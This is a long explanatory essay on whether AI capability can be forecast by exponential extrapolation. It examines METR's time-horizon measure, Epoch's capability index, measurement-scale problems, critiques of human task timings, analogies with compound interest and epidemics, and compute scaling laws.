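# Whether exponential extrapolation is a valid way to forecast AI capability, and how far comparisons with finance hold

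## What it means to say that AI is improving exponentially

To extrapolate exponentially, a forecaster takes a quantity that has grown by about the same percentage in each past period, assumes it will keep doing so, and calculates when it will reach some level of interest. Forecasters of artificial intelligence rely heavily on this method because several measures of AI systems have risen along unusually regular curves. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a typical example in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). If the length of programming task that AI models can handle keeps doubling every six or seven months, models should manage a week-long (40-hour) task in 2027 and a month-long task in 2028.

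People disagree about how far to trust exponential extrapolations of AI progress, partly because they use the word "exponential" for different quantities. Writers have applied it to computing power, spending, revenue, test results and "capability" in general, and evidence about one of these may be of little use in judging another.

### Kinds of growth

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in every period, and exponentially if it gains the same percentage. A quantity that grows exponentially therefore always takes the same time to double, which is called its doubling time. With a starting value x₀ and a doubling time T, the value after a time t is x₀ × 2^(t/T).

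Suppose someone puts $1,000 into an account at 7% a year and leaves the interest there. The account earns $70 in the first year and $129 in the tenth, because the earlier interest also earns interest, and the balance after ten years is $1,967. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski gives a rule of thumb for how long investments or infections take to double, which is 72 divided by the percentage growth rate. At 7%, the rule gives 10.3 years, close to the exact figure of 10.2. If the saver instead withdrew the $70 every year, the total gain would grow linearly, reaching $700 after ten years.

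In compounding, what has already accumulated produces the next increase, as when interest earns interest. Compounding can produce exponential growth, but a quantity can also grow exponentially without it. If a firm decides to raise its advertising budget by 7% every year, the budget grows exponentially, even though last year's advertising money did not produce this year's.

The rates discussed for AI are far higher. If a measure doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a year and grows by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. After two years it has grown by a factor of 64. With a doubling time of seven months, the factor is only 3.3 after one year and about 11 after two. Both trends are exponential, but if they start from the same point, the faster one is almost six times as high after two years.

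Growth can also be superexponential, meaning that its percentage rate rises over time and doubling times shorten. An S-curve, also called a logistic or sigmoid curve, rises almost exponentially at first, starts to flatten at an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling. The table compares both with linear and exponential growth.

| Growth | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
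|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (adds 10) | 1 | 11 | 21 | 31 | 41 | 51 | 61 |
| Exponential (doubles) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Superexponential (times 2, then 3, then 4 ...) | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 | 5,040 |
| S-curve (ceiling of 33) | 1 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 11 | 16.5 | 22 |

An essay in Inference Review uses the same linear and exponential series as the table and continues them to the tenth step, where they reach 101 and 1,024. The exponential series stays below the linear one until the sixth step, so an exponential trend can look unimpressive for quite a while. The S-curve is hard to tell from the exponential at the start (1.9 against 2), but its ceiling is only 33. Superexponential growth can be faster than the table suggests. If the first doubling takes one year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into ten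 years, so the formula gives an infinite value at the end of the tenth year.

Charts of AI progress usually use a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling takes up the same height. Exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the reciprocal of the doubling time. Superexponential growth bends above that line, and an S-curve bends below it.

The same data look very different on an ordinary chart and a logarithmic one. Lee lists how long a human would need for the tasks that successive models could complete: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On an ordinary chart 20 centimetres high, with Opus 4.6 at the top, GPT-4 would sit about one millimetre above the bottom and GPT-5 five centimetres above it, so the step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 would take up three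 quarters of the height. A logarithmic chart gives every doubling the same height, so that step would take up two doublings, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, invisible on the ordinary chart, would take up three.

### Two measures: the time horizon and the ECI

Those task lengths come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR proposed expressing what a model can do in human working time. It pays skilled people to complete a set of tasks, records how long they take, and gives AI agents the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in skilled-human time, at which METR's fitted curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. The 80% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%, so it is shorter. The tasks come mostly from software engineering,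 machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from a question about programming-language syntax, which takes a person seconds, to jobs such as speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, which takes about eight hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* addresses several misreadings of the term "time horizon". A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts only work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces, so solving 1,000 one-hour problems in a row does not give a model a 1,000-hour horizon. The people who supply the timings know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. The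 horizon also depends on the field. METR (2026) found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. It estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, which are fixed tests for AI models, into a single score per model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines them because a single benchmark stops distinguishing the leading models once they all score near the top. On MMLU, a widely used set of questions from many academic subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, but since 2024, as Lee recounts, the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. The ECI uses a statistical model to estimate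 how hard each benchmark is from the results of AI models that took several of them, and an AI model gets a higher score by doing better on harder benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch explains in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. To make a score concrete, Epoch converts it back into the expected result on each benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, adds that the method uses no information about dates or computing power, so any regular trend over time has to come from the test results.

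The same series of models can show linear growth on the ECI and exponential growth in time horizon. Ramez Naam, a technology writer and critic of the more dramatic forecasts, compares the two measures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026). Among the models METR has measured, each doubling of the 80% time horizon went with a gain of about five ECI points. At that rate, a 15-point gain corresponds to a horizon about eight times as long.

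### What people have called exponential

Computing power is the clearest case, because we can count chips and arithmetic operations. In *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates that computing power and algorithmic efficiency (the performance developers get from a given amount of computing power) are each growing more than threefold a year.

Sceptics often use the word "exponential" to describe spending on AI. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith summarises their case, including the argument that research has diminishing returns, so faster AI progress will require exponentially more compute and money. An optimist and a sceptic may agree on every data point in an exponential curve of investment, but the optimist takes it as a sign of momentum, while the sceptic takes it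 as a sign that progress is getting more expensive.

The steepest growth figures are for revenue. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company's revenue had grown about tenfold a year. It went from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025 (transcript of *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*).

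METR made the classic claim about time horizons in March 2025, when it reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for The New York Times, compared METR's chart with Moore's law in an April 2026 article that The Indian Express carried. Gordon Moore, a cofounder of Intel, had seen the density of components on a chip doubling roughly every year and predicted that it would continue. Roose says the observation has held up for more than 50 years. He gave METR's doubling time as seven months at first and three to four months more recently. On 20 November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update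 includes much longer and more open-ended tasks than the original set. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse at work that calls for judgment than at coding.

"Exponential" is also applied to AI capability in general. In the same interview, Amodei distinguished one "fast exponential" for what models can do from another for how quickly the economy adopts them. He described the first as progress from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student, and then to doctoral and professional work. Nobody has assigned numbers to those levels, so "exponential" here describes the overall rise more than a percentage rate. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, extrapolated from measured trends to similarly general claims in September 2025. PPC Land reports that he projected models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour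 day by mid-2026, and that at least one would match human experts across many industries before the end of that year. Others treat the measures as interchangeable. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* (November 2026), the political writer Richard Hanania quotes a critic who says that the METR chart, the ECI and RE-Bench (a test of AI research engineering) all show "rapid, exponential growth".

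### The objection in three parts

The usual objection is that AI capability does not behave like money in an account. It packs together three claims that need different evidence.

One criticism is that capability has no unit that can double. Money has a unit and a true zero, so "twice as much money" has an exact meaning. But a student who scores 20% on an exam does not necessarily know twice as much as one who scores 10%, and GPT-5's score of 150 on the ECI does not make it 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130. Task length in minutes can double, but critics answer that a task twice as long does not necessarily require twice the ability, and that a test of tidy programming tasks may be a poor measure of ability at anything else. Part of Naam's complaint in November 2026 is similar. He accepts that the charts may be right about the benchmarks but denies that they describe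 real research work.

Another claim is that nothing makes AI capability compound. A bank adds interest to a balance, and the larger balance then earns more interest. A finished model does not improve on its own. Its successor is better because a company bought more chips, gathered more data and paid researchers to find improvements. The closest equivalent to interest would be feedback, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that this feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, but disputes that it will become self-sustaining.

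The remaining claim is that the growth rate is not stable. A fixed-rate account pays 7% by contract, whereas the published doubling time for METR's horizon fell from seven months to three or four within about a year. Lee doubts that anyone can yet say whether that acceleration was real. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could only place the model's horizon between 5 and 66 hours, a range of nearly four doublings. A three-year forecast multiplies the horizon by 35 if the doubling time is seven months and by 512 if it is four.

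A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Savings in an account with a variable interest rate have a unit and compound, but not at a stable rate. The advertising budget that rises by 7% a year has a unit and a stable rate, but does not compound.

Any trend may end, even for a quantity that passes on all three counts. An epidemic has a natural unit, the infected person, and a clear mechanism, since each case produces more cases, but it still slows when few people remain to infect. A common slogan is that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, grants that this is technically true but calls it an annoying talking point, because it doesn't specify when growth will slow. Amodei conceded that his own company's revenue cannot keep growing tenfold a year, because "the GDP is only so large".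 No one has named a comparable limit for the trend in METR's chart, and Beth Barnes, who runs METR, told Roose that she was not sure how long it would continue.

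## Whether AI capability has a unit that can double

One objection is that AI capability has no unit that can double, because tests mostly show which of two models is better, not how much better.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Length is a ratio scale, with equal units and a true zero. A four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre one, even when both are measured in feet. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale. Each degree is the same amount of warming, but zero is only the freezing point of water, so a rise from 10°C to 20°C is not a physical doubling. In Fahrenheit, the same rise is from 50 to 68. An ordinal scale gives only the order, as with finishing places in a race, where the runner-up may have lost by a second or an hour.

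Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period, so measuring it requires a ratio scale, where zero is not arbitrary. GPT-5's ECI score is 15% above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only because Epoch set the two at 150 and 130. If Epoch had chosen 50 and 30, which would fit the test results equally well, the gap would be 67%. An interval scale, where zero is arbitrary, can support the weaker claim that gains are doubling. If a score rises by 1 point, then 2, then 4, its gains double wherever zero is set. Linear growth also stays linear if the zero or the unit changes.

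On an ordinal scale, even the shape of the curve is arbitrary. The table below shows five imaginary AI models released a year apart. Three testers rank them in the same order but give them different scores.

| Year of release | Tester A | Tester B | Tester C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 75 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 93.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 96.9 |

Tester A sees steady linear progress, Tester B sees exponential growth with a doubling time of one year, and Tester C sees progress that has almost stopped. All three rank the models in the same order, and simple formulas convert each column into the others (B's number is 2 to the power of A's). Proving that one tester has the right curve would require evidence that equal steps on that tester's scale are equal amounts of ability, which a ranking doesn't provide.

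### How METR and Epoch estimate their numbers

METR and Epoch both use item response theory, a branch of statistics that exam designers use to estimate, from a table of right and wrong answers, how able each candidate is and how hard each question is. The chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the two. METR's version is:

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a skilled human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. METR knows t and whether the model succeeded, and finds the values of h and β that fit best.

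Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 0.6. On a 60-minute task the gap is zero and the chance of success is 50%. A 30-minute task is one doubling shorter, so the chance is σ(0.6), or 65%. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, so the chance is σ(−1.2), or 23%. The model's 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, the task length at which its chance of success is 80%.

Epoch's formula for the ECI is:

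expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that describes how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch has no outside measurement of difficulty, so it estimates all three from the scores. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), explains that Epoch can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie ability to an outside measure such as human time, but that the resulting index is harder to interpret than a number of minutes.

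The two formulas have the same form, with C in place of log₂ h. METR therefore also estimates ability on a scale of equal steps, where each step doubles the horizon. The exponential appears when METR converts the logarithm back into minutes.

Naam's figure of about five ECI points per doubling of the 80% horizon can be used to convert between the two measures. If a model with an ECI score of C₀ has a horizon of h₀, a model with a score of C should have a horizon of h₀ × 2^((C − C₀)/5). Epoch estimates that the best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. At that rate, the horizon should double three times a year, or once every four months. The next table projects this growth from a starting horizon of one hour, chosen only to keep the numbers round.

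| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 150 | 165 | 180 | 195 |
| 80% time horizon | 1 hour | 8 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours |

The first row rises in a straight line, so its percentage growth falls from 10% in the first year to 8% in the third. The second row describes the same models but grows by 700% every year.

Small errors in the exchange rate grow quickly. After three years, the horizon would be 181 times as long at six points per doubling and about 2,400 times as long at four. In September Naam called the exchange rate Epoch's own rule of thumb and used it to estimate that two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 4 and 11 hours respectively. Any error in the rate carries over into both estimates.

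Statements about the speed of progress also depend on equal intervals. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (November 2026) reports METR's estimate that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have gained points on Anthropic's own version of the ECI 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This comparison requires a point gained in 2026 to be worth as much as a point gained in 2024, though it does not require a true zero. If the later points were worth half as much, the ratio would be 0.95, and progress would not have accelerated.

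### Why equal steps in the data may not be equal gains in ability

Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental traits, have long struggled with this problem in people. Designers of IQ tests fix the average score at 100 and fit the ranking of test-takers to a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by definition. The logistic function similarly defines which steps are equal in the ECI. If successive models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on a benchmark, the logistic function makes these equal steps of about one unit each. Statisticians often use a function based on the bell curve instead, and it usually fits such data about as well. With that function, if the first step is again one unit, the next two are only about 0.9 and 0.8.

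A change of that kind alters the details of the ECI trend more than its overall shape. Epoch's assumption that benchmark curves differ only in how they are shifted and stretched matters more. If their shapes can also differ, many sets of capability scores fit the results equally well, and these sets have only the order of the models in common.

Designers also build benchmarks around the models they expect to test. A test that every model passes or every model fails is of little use, so new benchmarks tend to distinguish between the models available at the time. Since 2024, many have required several steps of reasoning, which developers have also trained newer models to do. On such tasks, small differences in accuracy at each step become larger differences in overall success. If one model gets each step right 90% of the time and its successor 95%, their success rates on a ten-step task are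 35% and 60%.

Epoch's slope α can correct for this only as far as its assumption about curve shapes holds. METR's suite also combines very short single-step tasks with much longer ones. Both measures could therefore bend upwards where multi-step tasks take over from single-step ones. Both show progress speeding up in 2024, but this is weaker evidence than the same result from two independent measurements would be.

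One complication with human working time is that it may rise exponentially with difficulty. A mechanic might change a tyre in ten minutes and rebuild an engine in a 40-hour week. The engine takes 240 times as long, but few people would say it demands 240 times as much skill. Psychologists who study how long people take to answer test questions often use models in which time is proportional to 2^(difficulty − skill), or the same formula with another base. With base 2, each one-unit increase in difficulty doubles the time, and a more skilled person is faster by the same factor on every question.

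If the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, the time horizon of AI systems will double at regular intervals even if their ability rises in equal steps. The exponential trend would then come from the human times used to measure the horizon, and AI ability itself could be rising in a straight line.

The plain test score supports the same conclusion. METR's tasks range from about one second to 30 hours, a span of nearly 17 doublings. If they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the horizon would mean solving about another 6% of the tasks. If a model series gained 18 percentage points a year, its horizon would then double every four months. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post, similarly suggests that the horizon may add little information beyond accuracy on the benchmark.

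Treating the horizon itself as an amount of ability gives strange results. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at 719. On a linear scale, the difference of 426 minutes would make one product update a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. The same update was 1.3 doublings on a logarithmic scale, compared with about 14 doublings from a one-second horizon to Opus 4.5.

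Opus 4.6's horizon is very uncertain, but the argument does not depend on the exact numbers. In any series that doubles, each doubling adds as much as everything before it. Savers accept this about a bank balance because every dollar is worth the same. It sounds wrong for AI because few people think of ability as made up of equal units. This intuition is evidence against treating minutes as amounts of ability, but it is not proof, because intuitions about ability may be distorted.

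### Does human time track difficulty for AI?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with f(log₂ t), where f is a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The curve can rise at different rates in different places but cannot fall. All 26 models share the same f, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI in the same way for every model.

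Their fuller version also lets each task's difficulty vary around the curve, because two one-hour tasks may not be equally hard. It allows for similarities within the 79 families of related tasks and between repeated attempts at one task. Those attempts were far from independent. In 83% of cases where a model tried the same task several times, it always succeeded or always failed, whereas METR's simpler approach would predict about 60%.

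The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its length, which supports METR's assumption. But it is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and have the same height on METR's chart.

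Nguyen and Fithian used cross-validation to check that the more flexible curve had not merely fitted noise. They divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from a curve fitted to the other four. Both of their statistical models predicted better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. The methods gave nearly the same answers for the strongest AI models, so the reanalysis changes little for the most recent ones.

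It does not overturn the trend either. Neither METR's formula nor the spline uses release dates, so neither builds in the regular growth over time. Nguyen and Fithian write that "the observed exponential growth is entirely empirical and we do not challenge it here".

They also estimated each AI model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. In their view, METR may have been measuring ability all along and calling it a time horizon. This fits the psychometric objection, because the straight line on METR's logarithmic chart is also very nearly a line of steadily rising ability.

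Each additional unit of ability in this sense multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, however hard. Odds are a ratio scale, so they provide a measure of performance that can double. But doubling the odds of solving test problems is not the same as doubling ability at the subject. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts has odds of 999 to 1, which is 111 times the odds of a model that fails once in 10. That difference could decide whether anyone can use an autopilot, but it hardly matters for a program that suggests captions for holiday photographs.

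The flat stretch is also a reason to be cautious about extrapolation. Nguyen and Fithian analysed tasks of only up to about 30 hours, and they see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same line. If each doubling of human time beyond 30 hours added twice as much difficulty as before, the doubling time of AI models' horizon would go from four months to eight, even if the models kept improving at the same rate. If the line flattened out instead, the horizon would rise sharply even if ability improved no faster.

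The longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update move into this territory, but their human times are estimates, according to Newsroom America.

### Whose minutes, and on which tasks

The length of a task depends on the person doing it and on the examples that METR chooses. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, an early critique from 2025, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that the time needed to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on the length of the passage. They thought a tester could assemble one reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that put GPT-4's horizon at 30 seconds and another that put it at 20 minutes.

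METR's expansion of its task suite in January 2026 partly tests how much its time-horizon estimates depend on the choice of tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR (2026) thought that the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The largest shift was 1.2 doublings, which matters a lot for a single estimate but is much smaller than the roughly five doublings between 30 seconds and 20 minutes. The old and new suites share many tasks, however, so an entirely new suite could produce a larger shift.

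Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), criticizes both the tasks and the human timings. METR itself lists several ways in which its tasks differ from ordinary work. A computer can score them, the agent does not have to deal with other agents, resources are rarely tight, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and little changes unless the agent changes it. METR also rated tasks for such "messiness", and no model it had then tested succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. But the newest of those models was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, so the figure describes an old generation of models. It also measures only how well models did at one time, and performance that starts low can still rise exponentially.

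Witkin also suspects that some models' training data included the answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's original suite, have public solutions. Of the 35 HCAST task families he could identify in the suite, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions. Memorised answers would lengthen the measured horizon, and growth would look too fast if newer models had memorised more of them.

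Witkin's main complaint is about the people whose working times define the unit. METR found them mainly through its employees' professional contacts and used 286 successful attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task. It paid them by the hour, which Witkin thinks rewarded slow work, but the bonuses he describes also rewarded speed. The fastest person to finish a task received a bonus equal to the full hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone took. If the average was four hours, someone who dawdled for an extra hour would gain an hour's pay but might lose a bonus worth four hours' pay.

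The current suite still suffers from small samples and guesswork. Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. For 29% of tasks, METR had no valid measured time and used an expert's estimate instead. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range the leading models were passing through in 2025. METR (2026) described even its enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already do almost all of it.

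METR concedes in its notes on the method's limits that different conventions for timing people could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, and that top engineers would be faster than the people it timed. It also left out failed human attempts, because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Counting them as evidence that a task takes longer would have raised the measured task lengths. Horizons also depend on the statistical model. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with smaller effects on older ones.

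Familiarity with the work makes a larger difference. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, by the blogger tuesdaybornwhale, describes a small METR experiment with real problems from one of its own code repositories. Outside programmers took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI models performed in line with METR's other results only when METR measured task length by the outsiders' times. Access to AI tools also matters. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's method to another benchmark, bases its task lengths on an AI researcher working without AI assistance, whereas METR let people use language models on some of its longest tasks. People finish sooner with AI assistance, so the same AI model would receive a shorter time horizon.

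The effect of such an error on a forecast depends on whether it is constant across tasks. If METR's programmers took ten times too long on every task, all horizons would be ten times too long, but the doubling time would be unaffected. With a doubling time of four months, correcting the error would delay every milestone by about 13 months. If the error grew with task length, the doubling time would be wrong too. Suppose METR's times were right for one-minute tasks but four times too long for 16-hour tasks. After correction, the two would be eight doublings apart instead of ten, so a measured doubling time of seven months would really be almost nine. Experts may well have a bigger advantage on long tasks, where knowing the project saves more time, but testing this would require repeated timings of experts and newcomers across the whole range of task lengths.

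Defenders of the time horizon often reply that METR found similar growth in other fields. But according to a comment published by Transformer, which ran an edited version of Witkin's essay, many of those studies used annotators' guesses about how long tasks take humans, and their tasks were equally unrealistic. If so, a shared bias could explain some of the similarity in growth.

### Forecasting a measurement without defining ability

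The best defence of METR's trend is that it measures tasks in human time, so it doesn't need a unit of ability. Minutes have equal units and a true zero, and converting them into hours leaves the doubling time unchanged. It is therefore meaningful to say that the horizon on METR's tasks doubled in seven months, whether or not it is meaningful to say that AI became twice as capable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that human time also puts GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent paragraph, on the same chart as models that write complex programs.

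A forecaster can therefore be right or wrong about the horizon without settling what capability is, as long as there is an agreed procedure for measuring the horizon. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Less than two months later, after METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) that her software forecasts had been much too conservative. But the procedure was so imprecise that METR's range for Opus 4.6, a model that already existed, was 5 to 66 hours, which included all three of her figures for the end of the year.

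Changing the unit does not change the date at which a trend reaches a threshold, as long as the forecaster converts the whole curve to the new unit. Suppose the best 80% horizon is 4 hours and someone wants to know when it will reach 32 hours. That takes three doublings, or one year at four months each. The same increase is 15 points on the ECI, which also takes one year at 15 points a year. Forecasters can therefore describe this progress as linear or exponential and still expect the same models on the same day.

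Two forecasters would disagree if one drew a straight line in minutes and the other drew one on a logarithmic scale. If the horizon had risen from 30 minutes to 4 hours over the past year, the first would predict 7.5 hours a year later and the second 32. The measurements can help to decide between the two, because the horizon has not grown by the same number of minutes each year. To make that choice, a forecaster needs a regular pattern, whether or not it is a pattern in "true" ability.

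The defence leaves open why a particular horizon matters. Investors, governments and AI developers want to know when AI will be able to run a research project or replace an employee, and someone still has to work out what horizon on METR's tasks corresponds to those abilities. The relationship may be weak, especially if real workplace tasks are harder for AI than benchmark tasks of the same length. It may also change as the horizon grows, since a month of work includes decisions about what to do next that rarely come up in an hour-long exercise.

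Some abilities may hardly follow the trend. Newsroom America reports that, in the November update, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations and its researchers considered none of the results useful. The doubling time on coding tasks does not predict when that will change.

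## What makes a quantity compound: savings, epidemics and AI research

Savings accounts and epidemics both grow in proportion to their size, for well-understood reasons. Nobody has identified an equally clear mechanism in AI. A measure of AI progress can still double at regular intervals without such a mechanism, but whatever drives the doubling determines what could stop it.

### Deposits and infections

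A deposit grows in proportion to its size because a contract obliges the bank to pay interest on the whole balance. In symbols, dB/dt = r × B, where B is the balance, r is the interest rate and dB/dt is the speed at which the balance grows. Under the contract, the millionth dollar also earns the same rate as the first. If banks paid lower rates on larger balances, savings would still grow, but more slowly than an exponential.

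In an epidemic, each case causes more cases. The reproduction number is the average number of people one case infects. If it is 2 and each round of infection takes five days, 100 cases lead to 200 new ones and then to 400, doubling every five days. If it is 0.8, 100 cases lead to 80 and then to 64, and the outbreak ends after about 500 cases in all. Immunity lowers the reproduction number. If it starts at 2, it falls to 1 once half the population is immune, because half the contacts that would have spread the disease no longer do. An epidemic therefore grows like a deposit only at the start, while few people are immune.

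A balance can also double every year without earning any interest. Imagine two accounts that each open with $100. One pays 100% interest a year. The other pays none, but its owner adds $100 after one year, $200 after two and $400 after three. Both balances go from $100 to $200, $400 and $800. If the deposits then stop, the account with interest reaches $1,600 a year later, while the other stays at $800. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the first three years of balances alone, because they were the same in both accounts.

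In AI, the candidates for the role of interest are computing power, revenue and research, including research that AI systems do themselves.

### What more computing power buys

Developers can make a language model better by training it with more computing power, and scaling laws describe how much better. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured the "test loss" of many models. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and its loss is low if it gave high probabilities to the pieces that really came next. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts, Kaplan's group found that the loss fell along regular curves as compute, training data and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) increased. Details such as the model's depth and width made little difference. For compute, the relation was roughly:

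loss = constant × C^(−0.05)

This is a power law, because the loss depends on C, the amount of compute, raised to a fixed power. Each doubling of compute cuts the loss by about 3.4%, but takes twice as much additional compute as the doubling before. In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that halving the loss takes 20 doublings, or about a million times as much compute. He calculates that halving it with more data takes about 2,000 times as much data, and with more parameters about 8,000 times as many.

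GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. According to Kaplan's law, a 70-fold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 19%. Users noticed a large improvement each time, so a small change in loss can matter a lot. But in most industries, people would expect a 70-fold increase in resources to achieve more than a 19% improvement.

The laws excited developers because the returns, though poor, were predictable. The laws held over many orders of magnitude, so a company could train small models cheaply and use them to estimate how well a very expensive one would do. Ord adds that a big company could still afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and that the run might be worth the price if the resulting model could do a large share of human work.

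In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the advice of Kaplan's group, which had recommended enlarging the model much faster than the dataset as the compute budget grows. Hoffmann's group trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on four times as much text as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla performed better with the same amount of compute. This was a gain in efficiency, but it did not remove the diminishing returns. Ord notes that on Hoffmann's curve, each further improvement takes even more compute than a power law would predict. One reason is that some text is unpredictable even for a perfect model, so the loss cannot fall below a certain level.

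Researchers still use the scaling laws, in which each additional unit of compute reduces loss by less than the last. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) treats these diminishing returns as part of what Kaplan's group established. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) finds it more surprising that the laws have carried over from one way of building models to another. Lu explains this by treating "compute" in these laws as an abstract amount of work, so the resources progress actually requires also depend on how efficiently developers can do that work.

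The classical scaling laws assume that a model trains on fresh text once, but fresh text is limited. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends these laws by counting text that is not fresh as an equivalent amount of fresh text. The resulting law has separate regimes in which compute, data or model size limits progress, and non-fresh text becomes less effective as scale increases.

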